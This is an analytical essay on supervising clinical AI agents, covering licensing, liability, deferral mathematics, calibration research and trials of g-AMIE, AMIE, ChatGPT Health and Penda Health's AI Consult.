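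Models also change faster than people. Licensing boards can renew an NP's licence every few years because an NP's skills change little from week to week, but a developer can replace a model overnight. Morrell and colleagues propose that the FDA review a product again only if a change was not among those the manufacturer specified in advance and also gave the product a new intended use. An unplanned change that made the ear-infection product worse at treating ear infections would not trigger a review, because the intended use would be the same. Bressman and colleagues' annual tests would catch the change, but possibly not until eleven months later.

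Proponents of licensing can reply that an operator can test a new version on thousands of cases before using it with patients, whereas no board could examine every NP before every shift. This reply is strong for anything a test can measure, but a supervised pilot is harder to repeat. If a pilot takes six months and the developer releases a new version every three months, the newest version will never have completed a pilot. A hospital would often do better to keep the older version, whose record it knows, unless the new one is much more capable.

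The licence described in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* (Trang, 2025) would go to developers and cover the base model. But a hospital can greatly change how an agent behaves by changing its instructions and tools, even if the base model stays the same. Bergman makes this objection to a federal plan for reviewing powerful models, arguing that clinical risk arises where people deploy a model. The objection applies equally to a licence for the base model.

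Physicians also have a better idea of where NPs will struggle than of where an AI model will fail. They know roughly what NP training covers, and if an NP struggles with a simple case, they expect trouble with a harder one. A model may recognise a rare blood disease and then fail to ask a patient about weight loss. Physicians therefore have little basis for deciding which of its functions to switch off. Uniform testing helps here too, because every copy of a model takes the same tests. A hospital could learn more about a model's measured skills than it knows about its own staff, but it would learn nothing about situations the testers did not think of. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting sepsis, to show that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients.

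Caps on supervision limit how many clinicians a physician may supervise, which makes sense when each clinician sees one patient at a time. Morrell and colleagues regard software's ability to treat many patients at once as an advantage, but the work of supervising it grows in proportion to the number of patients. An agent that handles 20,000 consultations a fortnight would produce 2,000 charts for review under Missouri's 10 percent rule. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 167 hours, or the full working time of two physicians. If physicians had to review every case, as in the supervisory model, the hospital would need about 21 of them. A cap for AI should therefore limit the number of cases per supervisor rather than the number of agents, which has little bearing on the supervisor's workload.

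Park and Newbold recall Toyota's principle that a machine should stop itself and alert a person when something goes wrong, which allowed one worker to tend many machines. This works well for faults that a machine can detect, such as a jammed part, but an agent that has misdiagnosed a patient usually has no comparable sign that something is wrong.

Complete logs are a better way to handle the volume of consultations. An NP's chart is a summary written by the NP, whereas an agent's log can include every question it asked and every result it received. A reviewer could use software to search all 20,000 consultations for patients with a fever whom the agent never asked about recent travel. This should catch more of the errors that someone thinks to search for than reading a random tenth of the charts would.

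Emanuel goes further and questions whether people should review each case at all. He expects that human oversight may make results worse as models become more accurate (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). This would happen if supervisors overruled correct decisions more often than they fixed wrong ones. A hospital can measure this for a particular task, and should do so before adding or removing a reviewer.

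Finally, an NP who exceeds their scope risks their licence and livelihood, which gives them a personal reason to be careful with each patient that software doesn't have. Suspending a model's licence costs the developer revenue, so the developer has good reason to test the model thoroughly while building it. But that incentive affects whether the agent calls a physician about a particular patient only through the habits the agent learned in training.

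A board could withdraw a model everywhere within minutes, while a case against a clinician may take months. This speed is an advantage in an emergency. But other clinicians can usually see the patients of a suspended NP, whereas suspending a model that ran hundreds of rural clinics would leave all of them without their clinician on the same day. The board might therefore hesitate for longer than it should. Clinics that rely on an agent need a fallback, such as a second developer's model or physicians on the phone, partly so that regulators can suspend the agent without cutting off patients' care.

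### Liability

Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so it is uncertain who would pay for its mistakes. Morrell and colleagues expect claims over an independent product to fall on the developer and the institution that uses it. A physician who oversees a product might be liable for supervising it inadequately, as physicians can be when they supervise NPs. Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and the institution liable for high-risk functions, and the developer for lower-risk functions that the model performs with more autonomy. Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner* adds that a clear division of liability would help a market for AI insurance develop.

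A division like this gives developers a reason to keep having a physician sign every decision, whether or not the physician has time to think about it. The GP who signed Emily Chesterton's prescription among hundreds of others was in that position. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that liability should depend on how far a system operates without human review that is meaningful rather than merely formal. That is a good principle, and logs would make it easier to apply because they can record how long a reviewer spent on each case and how often the reviewer changed the decision.

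Under Missouri law, the state medical board may not discipline a physician over care delegated to an NP if the physician has followed the statute and its rules. The law also lets a physician refuse, without penalty, to supervise a particular NP. Hospitals should give the same right to refuse to any physician they ask to take responsibility for an AI agent.

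## The mathematics of deferring to a supervisor

Hardly anyone has tested the percentages and caps in delegation rules, but a little mathematics can show what a good rule would depend on. Suppose an agent must either handle a case alone or leave it to its supervisor. Let *a* be the probability that the agent gets the case wrong, and *s* the probability that the supervisor does. Let *L* be the cost of an error and *k* the cost of asking, which is mostly the supervisor's time. Acting alone costs *aL* on average. Deferring costs *sL* + *k*, since the supervisor can be wrong too. The agent should therefore defer when

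*aL* > *sL* + *k*, or equivalently *a* − *s* > *k*/*L*.

In practice nobody knows *a* or *s* exactly, and *k* rises when many cases reach the supervisor at once.

### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The oldest version of this rule has no supervisor. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to classify an input. Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to refusing, which amounts to setting *s* to zero. The system then refuses when *a* > *k*/*L*, that is, when its probability of being right is below 1 − *k*/*L*. If the penalty is 5 for asking and 100 for an error, an agent that follows Chow's rule asks whenever its probability of being right is below 95 percent. If the penalty for an error is 500, it asks whenever that probability is below 99 percent.

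But someone still has to decide the case after the machine refuses, and that person may do worse than the machine. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) give the example of a program that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the program should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty. They call their approach "learning to defer" and prove that it reduces to Chow's when the supervisor's expected loss is the same on every case.

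*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the best possible rule when asking carries no penalty, which is to defer whenever the supervisor is at least as likely to be right as the agent. If asking carries a penalty *k* and an error causes a loss *L*, the agent should defer only when its probability of error exceeds the supervisor's by more than *k*/*L*. If *k* is 5 and *L* is 100, that threshold is 5 percentage points. An agent that is 70 percent likely to be right should therefore keep the case if its supervisor is 72 percent likely to be right, even though both are quite unsure.

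Mozannar and Sontag also argue that developers should account for the supervisor's strengths when training the machine. If the supervisor is already excellent on one group of cases, a simple model is more useful if it learns the other group well than if it is mediocre at both. They expect the gain from this approach to be larger when data or model capacity is limited, so it may be small for today's large models.

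### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An agent receives 1,000 cases, 900 routine and 100 complex. The agent errs on 1 percent of routine cases and the supervisor on 0.5 percent. The agent errs on 15 percent of complex cases and the supervisor on 5 percent. Asking the supervisor costs 5.

| Policy | Cases escalated | Errors | Total cost if an error costs 100 | Total cost if an error costs 500 |
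|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never asks | 0 | 24 | 2,400 | 12,000 |
| The agent asks about the 60 complex cases it recognises | 60 | 18 | 2,100 | 9,300 |
| A category rule sends 90 complex and 100 routine cases | 190 | 14.5 | 2,400 | 8,200 |
| Ideal: exactly the 100 complex cases | 100 | 14 | 1,900 | 7,500 |

When the agent decides for itself which cases are complex, it makes 9 errors on routine cases and 6 on the 40 complex cases it fails to recognize, and the supervisor makes 3 on the other 60. Like a hospital's early warning score, the category rule applies however confident the agent is. Under this rule, the agent makes 8 errors on routine cases and 1.5 on complex cases it handles alone, and the supervisor makes 5.

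The category rule leads to 3.5 fewer errors than self-recognition but requires 130 more questions, which cost 650. It is therefore the better policy when an error costs more than 650/3.5, or about 186. Most of its waste comes from the 100 routine cases, where asking costs 500 and the supervisor prevents half an error. In the 90 complex cases, asking costs 450 and the supervisor prevents nine errors.

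The example favours self-recognition because it assumes that the agent errs no more often on the complex cases it misses than on those it recognises. An agent that fails to see that a case is complex has probably misunderstood it. Suppose it would err on 10 percent of the 60 cases it recognises and 22.5 percent of the 40 it misses, so that its overall error rate is still 15 percent. Self-recognition then leaves 21 errors instead of 18. With an error cost of 100, the total is 2,400, the same as if the agent never asked.

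An operator can also use both policies together. If the agent recognises 6 of the 10 complex cases that the category rule misses, errors fall to 13.9. At an error cost of 500, the total is 7,930, lower than for either policy alone. This assumes that the agent doesn't tend to miss the same cases as the rule, so the real gain could be smaller.

### Whether an agent knows when it is likely to be wrong

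Self-recognition depends on calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that a constant bias in an agent's confidence raises its expected cost. Even a moderate bias can stop the agent from asking its supervisor. If the agent in the example overstated its chances of being right by 13 points, it would report 98 percent confidence on the complex cases, where it is right 85 percent of the time. Under Chow's 95 percent threshold, it would handle them all alone.

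In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had three models estimate their chances of success before carrying out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The strongest model was overconfident by 13 percentage points, and the two weaker models by 22 and 38. On one task the weakest and the strongest model both predicted an 88 percent chance of success, but the strongest succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and the weakest in none.

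Language models also tend to be most overconfident on hard questions, where overconfidence does the most harm. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which were 88 percent confident on average and right 79 percent of the time. The gap was widest on hard questions, and the models were underconfident on easy ones. An agent with this pattern asks its supervisor for help too rarely on complex cases and too often on routine ones.

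Later models vary a lot. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and graded them by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four answers and always states 25 percent scores 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models did worse. The best two scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. The paper stresses that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but those are the two models that scored 0.103.

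#### Ranking cases

A badly calibrated agent can still be useful if it is less confident on the cases it gets wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of resolving. Its estimates for the 87 that qualified averaged 61.7 percent, but it resolved only nine (10.3 percent). Still, in a randomly chosen pair of one resolved and one unresolved conjecture, the resolved one had the higher estimate about 71 percent of the time. That figure is rough because the model resolved so few.

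An operator can use past records to correct this kind of overconfidence. If an agent has been right 85 percent of the time when it states 98 percent confidence, the operator can treat 98 as 85. No such correction helps if the agent is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. This may be why systems of similar accuracy can need very different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases and the other 29.6 percent.

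When and how the operator asks for the estimate may also matter. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77 percent success rate but succeeded only 22 percent of the time. Agents' estimates before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. Agents were best calibrated when the researchers told them to look for bugs.

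Another remedy is to set separate thresholds for different kinds of case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's single threshold is no longer the best when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a threshold for each class. An agent could, for example, ask its supervisor when it is less than 99 percent confident about chest pain or less than 90 percent confident about a rash.

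#### Acting on confidence

An agent may not act sensibly even when it is told how likely it is to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then let them implement it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when accuracy was about 53 percent, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at about 91 percent. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted how cautious it would be. The researchers then trained one model to work through the costs step by step, and it chose correctly almost every time when the prompt supplied the accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up and chose correctly only about 84 percent of the time, so the training had taught it to weigh the costs but not to estimate its own accuracy.

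You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, offered seven models an expert's answer in exchange for a score penalty. At the highest penalty, even a correct expert answer scored less than a wrong answer of the model's own, so asking always lowered the score. The models still asked between 21 and 94 percent of the time. When there was no penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60 to 95 percent changed how often they asked by less than 6 percentage points, although the best policy would have changed it by at least 42. How often these models asked therefore depended little on *k* and *s*. Most of them were small, but in a wider test of 46 models, 16 also asked more than half the time at the highest penalty.

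In a separate experiment, the same researchers had ordinary software, instead of the models, make the choice by applying the expected-score rule. This gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question, where a correct answer earns 1. The software did as well when it used each model's average accuracy as when it used the model's confidence on each question. These results are fairly strong evidence for keeping the deferral rule outside the agent, and some evidence that a good record of average performance can replace the agent's stated confidence. But an average works only for the mix of cases it came from, so an operator would need one for each category of case.

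### A supervisor with a queue

The calculations so far assume that each question to the supervisor carries a penalty of 5, however many cases are escalated. If the 1,000 cases arrive over a week, the supervisor works 40 hours and each escalated case takes 12 minutes on average, then the 60 cases that the agent recognises take up 30 percent of the supervisor's time. The 190 cases escalated under the category rule take up 95 percent.

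Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to human review. If cases arrive at random, the average wait before the supervisor starts on a case is

*W* = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × *m*.

Here *ρ* is the share of the supervisor's time spent on reviews, *m* is the average length of a review, and *c* is the standard deviation of review lengths divided by their average. With *c* = 1, the average wait is 5 minutes under self-recognition and 3.8 hours under the category rule, which is 44 times as long for about three times as many questions.

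At an error cost of 500, the category rule was ahead by 1,100. If each hour that a case waits costs more than about 1.5, the delays cancel out this lead. The operator could fix most of the problem by making the rule more precise. If it sent the supervisor 50 routine cases instead of 100, the average wait would fall to 28 minutes, and the agent and supervisor would together make only one extra error every four weeks.

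For some actions, waiting for a supervisor does more harm than the average suggests. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, points out that escalation fails if the wait outlasts the time in which someone can still undo the action. It requires the system to treat the action as denied if no operator can respond in time. This is sensible for a large payment, but denying urgent treatment can endanger a patient.

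When supervisors are scarce, a fixed threshold is usually wrong. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, note that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. A fixed threshold overloads reviewers when many doubtful posts arrive and leaves their time unused when few do. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to a reviewer only if the expected harm from leaving it to the machine exceeds the harm from delaying other posts. Mozannar and Sontag's rule still holds in this setting if *k* includes the harm from that delay. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the best policy for a language model with this kind of queue and find that the model should defer less often as the backlog grows.

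Bartolucci and Vivo similarly conclude that it is rational for busy reviewers to check fewer outputs and to check them less carefully. Both results take the number of reviewers as given. A hospital that followed them without question would give the least scrutiny to patients who arrive on its busiest days. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's load instead. Above the limit, the operator has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

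Adding an agent can also make an overloaded team busier. Suppose a task takes a person 20 minutes by hand. With an agent, the person spends 12 minutes reviewing each task, and one task in ten comes back later and needs 90 minutes of repair. The average is 12 minutes of review plus 9 of repair, or 21 minutes, so the agent has added work even though nine tasks in ten take less time.

### A tired supervisor

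If supervisors make more mistakes when they have more cases, *s* also depends on how often the agent asks. Under the category rule, the supervisor makes 5 errors on 190 cases. If the heavy load doubled those errors, the total would rise to 19.5 and, at an error cost of 500, the policy would cost 10,700, compared with 9,300 for self-recognition with a rested supervisor. The category rule no longer costs less once the load raises the supervisor's error rate by about 44 percent.

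It is hard to say how likely that is. Burns and colleagues' study of busy anaesthetists measured patients' outcomes and not the anaesthetists' mistakes.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier methods for assuming that human accuracy never changes. It models a person who improves over the first few cases and then tires. In one version, accuracy starts at 90 percent, peaks at 100 and declines towards 70. The paper's system accounts for how many cases the person has already handled, and it was more accurate than methods that ignore fatigue. The tired people were simulated, so the result shows only that the method works if people tire in roughly this way.

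*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests measuring this in a real supervisor by planting known errors. It also suggests having people judge some past cases with ample time and comparing their judgements with what supervisors catch under a normal load. The difference estimates how much the load raises *s*.

### Checking a sample afterwards

Suppose the agent has made ten errors in the cases it handled alone, and the supervisor later checks a random tenth of those cases. The chance that this sample contains none of the errors is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so the chance that it contains at least one is 65 percent. If the supervisor recognises only half of the errors in the sample, the chance of finding at least one falls to 40 percent. For a 95 percent chance that the sample contains at least one error, the supervisor would have to check about 26 percent of the cases.

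Checking afterwards undoes none of the ten errors. If the supervisor had checked the sampled cases before the agent acted, the same work would have prevented about one error.

The sample does provide an estimate of the agent's error rate. Under the category rule, 810 cases a week never reach the supervisor, and without a sample nobody learns how many of them went wrong. Checking 81 of them a week costs 405. After ten weeks the supervisor would have checked 810 cases and found about ten errors, an error rate of 1.2 percent with a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.6 to 2.3 percent. That is precise enough to detect a rise to 5 percent, but not a rise to 1.5 percent.

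Saketos and colleagues model a system without such information, which learns whether an answer was right only if it deferred the case. After a few lucky results, the system can overestimate how reliable a type of answer is, stop deferring it and never get the feedback that would correct the mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming that answers are about as unreliable as the evidence allows, so it defers a lot at first and less as reviews accumulate. Hospitals similarly supervise new clinicians closely at first and less as their work is reviewed.

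The danger is real because plausible signs of confidence can be nearly useless. Saketos and colleagues had small models answer each question 20 times and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. This worked fairly well for mathematics. On medical exam questions, accuracy hardly varied with agreement unless all 20 answers matched, and even then the better model was right only 79 percent of the time. A sample must therefore include the cases on which the agent seems most certain.

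### Assumptions that fail in practice

The calculations assume that the supervisor's judgement is independent of the agent's, but the supervisor often starts from the agent's answer and its summary of the case. Suppose that automation bias leads the supervisor to accept the agent's answer without thought in half of the complex cases. The supervisor's error rate on complex cases then rises from 5 percent to 10 percent, compared with the agent's 15 percent. With this smaller advantage of 5 points, asking is only just worthwhile at an error cost of 100. Having the supervisor form an opinion before seeing the agent's answer may help, though it takes longer.

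Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose that 99 errors in 100 do 50 units of harm each and the other does 5,050. The average is 100, so an agent that uses the average asks only if the supervisor's error rate is at least 5 percentage points lower than its own. When a mistake would do 5,050 units of harm, the agent should ask if the difference is more than 0.1 points. An agent can therefore be right to handle one case alone at 90 percent confidence and wrong to handle another alone at 99 percent. The case for triggers for dangerous possibilities, such as a blood clot in a breathless patient, is thus stronger than a count of the errors they prevent would suggest.

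Finally, the basic rule treats asking as a single choice, but an agent usually works in steps and learns something from each. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats the choice as an optimal stopping problem, in which the agent decides after every step whether to hand over or carry on. An agent that has read a patient's notes might be 80 percent likely to be right, and 97 percent likely once it has also read her test results, so asking before it reads them would waste the supervisor's time. But waiting makes sense only while the next step is harmless, so the agent should decide whether to ask before it gives her a drug.

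## Experiments with AI under clinicians' supervision

A deferral rule compares the agent's error rate with the supervisor's. In several recent experiments the AI made fewer errors than its supervisors, the reverse of what most examples so far assumed.

### An AI that may not give advice

Google based one of these experiments on the way physicians oversee NPs and PAs. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE with "guardrails". It questions a patient by text but may not give a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient. A physician must approve any such advice later, much as in the supervisory model Morrell and colleagues proposed.

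The system has three parts, all built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. The first takes the history, draws up possible diagnoses, asks questions to tell them apart, and gives the patient a summary to correct. The second checks each reply for medical advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites it if necessary. The third writes a note for the physician and drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and next steps. The physician reads the note beside the full transcript, edits it, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The physician can do this hours after the chat.

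Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. They went through each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an NP or PA, and once with a primary care physician who had only a few years' experience. Half of the cases involved conditions that British guidance does not expect PAs to handle independently. Like the AI, the 20 NPs and PAs and the 20 early-career physicians were not allowed to give advice. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, supervised without knowing who or what had written each note.

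| Measure | g-AMIE | NPs and PAs | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Consultations that definitely contained advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervisor sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Overall quality after supervision rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

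The AI also asked about more of the "red flags", symptoms that could point to something serious. It covered 64.2 percent of those on the examiners' lists, while the two groups of clinicians covered 51.7 and 40.0 percent. Even good clinicians wouldn't ask about every item on such a list.

The AI kept to the ban on advice about as well as the NPs and PAs did. The exact rates are uncertain because a single evaluator judged each consultation, and what counts as advice is not always clear. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. In a clearer breach, a physician told a pregnant patient with epilepsy to expect blood tests that the supervisor had not yet agreed to.

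Supervising the AI took about 40 percent less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier Google study. At that rate, a physician could deal with about 1.7 times as many patients. That is useful, but far short of what one physician would need to oversee dozens of agents. The time saved compared with an ordinary appointment could be quite different. The AI's notes took slightly longer to review than the clinicians', probably because they were wordier.

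### What the supervisors' edits did

The physicians' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in 4 of 60 cases (6.7 percent), made them worse in 13 (21.7 percent) and left them about the same in 43. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur by chance about one time in 20. This suggests that the edits did harm, though the evidence that they did little good is stronger.

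The same supervisors improved the diagnosis in 20 percent of the early-career physicians' cases and 17 percent of the NPs' and PAs'. Vedadi and colleagues point out that regression towards the mean could explain part of this contrast. The AI's diagnoses were better to begin with, so supervisors had less room to improve them and more room to make them worse.

The edits had some value. Supervisors consistently corrected details that the AI had made up or got wrong, and such errors can affect the diagnosis. In one case g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. Supervisors also often added tests or more urgent care, which a score for diagnosis does not measure. Their edits tended to improve the AI's follow-up plans but worsen its choice of investigations. Independent physicians judged that in 43.3 percent of the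 AI's cases the supervisor had not edited the message to the patient appropriately.

### Clinicians in an unfamiliar role

Vedadi and colleagues, who all worked for Google's parent company, warn against treating the study as a fair contest between AI and clinicians. The clinicians had no training in consulting by text or in holding back advice, whereas Google had built g-AMIE for exactly this task. Physicians learn in medical school to form and test diagnoses while they take a history, so the ban on giving advice may have disrupted their reasoning. The study probably underestimates what all the clinicians can do. It also does not show that NPs and PAs are better than physicians in ordinary practice, partly because the NPs and PAs in this study had more years of experience.

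The supervisors had no special training either, and they complained that they could not contact the patient themselves. A physician who doubts a diagnosis would normally ask another question, but here the supervisors could only edit the text or request a new consultation. The finding about edits may therefore reflect the interface as much as the physicians. Still, all of the supervisors had supervised clinicians before, and reviewing a colleague's note is closer to their normal work than taking a history without giving advice.

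### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of AMIE, which could discuss possible diagnoses, with real patients. One hundred adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care practice. A physician watched every chat live and was to step in if there was a risk of harm, the AI distressed the patient, or the patient wanted to stop.

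No physician had to stop a chat. Three times, a physician added something: questions to rule out an emergency, advice on when to seek emergency care, and a correction when the AI described a past operation as upcoming. By the rule of three, 100 chats without a stop are compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3 percent. The researchers switched to a faster model after the first 50 patients, so the results for each model rule out only rates above about 6 percent.

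The clinic had also selected the patients. Triage staff had ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Even so, two of the 114 people who started a chat had an excluded problem, which the screening had missed because the reason recorded for their visit was not what they wanted to discuss.

The AI's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 56 percent of 98 cases, and its list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis in 90 percent. In 52 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test. Physicians who did not know the source rated the AI's diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinicians who later saw the patients. They rated the AI's plans about as safe as the clinicians' but less practical and cost-effective. The comparison is uneven because the clinicians could examine the patients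 and had received the AI's transcript.

In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, the clinician reported having no chance to read the AI's transcript or summary before the appointment. A physician can therefore remain uninformed even when an agent passes on everything it has learned.

Watching each chat live was a sensible way to begin, but it saved physicians no time. It corresponds roughly to direct supervision, level 2 on ten Cate's scale.

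### Emergencies that do not look like emergencies

Consumer chatbots have no triage staff to remove emergencies first and no physician supervising them. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases, presented each in 16 variations, and compared the chatbot's advice with the urgency three physicians had assigned.

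The chatbot did well on cases of moderate urgency. But it recommended too little urgency in 52 percent of true emergencies and too much in 65 percent of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes but missed some subtler ones, as Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* explains. For example, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or impending respiratory failure to see someone within 24 to 48 hours.

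These percentages don't measure how often the chatbot fails real users, because the 960 answers came from only 60 cases, all invented. Newer models may do better. But the pattern resembles Chan and Chen's finding that NPs' patients came to more harm when their cases looked simple.

Making the chatbot more cautious in every case would send even more people with minor complaints to hospital. The chatbot needs to get better at telling emergencies from minor complaints, or it needs a separate rule to catch the emergencies it misses. Medical Economics reports that its explanations sometimes mentioned the warning signs even when it advised waiting. Separate software could search for such signs in both the patient's words and the chatbot's explanation and, if it found any, direct the patient to emergency care regardless of the chatbot's advice.

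### Software that checks clinical officers

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the AI reviews the clinicians' work. Clinical officers there see most patients without a physician. A tool called AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in these studies, reads the record as the officer fills it in. It shows a green tick for no concern, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red alert for a serious one. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before going on, but still makes every decision.

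*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. For the rest, the tool ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts it would have shown. Physicians who did not know about the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits.

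| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35 to 29 percent, and the share with a treatment error from about 57 to 49 percent. Even when the tool's final rating of the diagnosis was green, the physicians still found a diagnostic error in 20.5 percent of visits, compared with 46.2 percent when it was red.

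OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it. The physicians rated written records, and the tool encouraged officers to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Eight days later, similar shares of patients said they felt no better (3.8 percent with the tool, 4.3 percent without).

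At first, officers who could see the alerts hardly acted on them. In both their group and the group without the tool, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the tool faster, had respected colleagues coach the officers, and told each officer how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share fell to about 20 percent among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among those without it.

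The tool flagged problems in two patients who later died. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing an officer without access to the tool, which had raised several red alerts that the officer could not see. An infant with low blood oxygen died after seeing an officer who did have access. The tool had recommended oxygen, but this was early in the study, when alerts did not always display properly, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

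### The Kenyan randomised trial

A trial that focused on patients' health began at Penda four days after that study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. Some clinics had far more patients in one group than the other. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, though this could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08). The likely effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

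This result rules out a large benefit in the first two weeks but not a modest one. Some officers in the control group may have used the tool in the earlier study and learned from it, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Experts again rated the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) leads with that result, although the trial's main question was whether patients got better.

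The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases, and in at least 521 of those the officer had not fully followed the advice. The experts saw the AI's advice when they judged the officers, which may have swayed them, but the gap between their ratings of the AI and of the officers is too wide for that to explain it entirely.

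The researchers added no incentives or enforcement to encourage officers to use the tool, so the trial shows roughly what happens when clinicians are free to ignore a usually reliable checker. As with hospital emergency teams, good alerts did not reliably lead to good responses. When an officer rejects a red alert, a clinic could refer it to a physician by phone. That would mean many calls at Penda, so the physician might take only those about dangerous conditions.

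### Physicians given faulty advice

Clinicians who always followed the AI's advice would be no safer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

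Physicians offered sound AI suggestions scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered faulty ones scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 points (8 to 20). If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, physicians lost about 28 points on each of those cases. About 70 percent of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the bad advice.

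The trial is good evidence that training does not make physicians immune to automation bias. It had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice. The AI was also wrong in half of its cases, which is unusual. Errors that common should have made the physicians suspicious, so they might be even less likely to notice a rare one.

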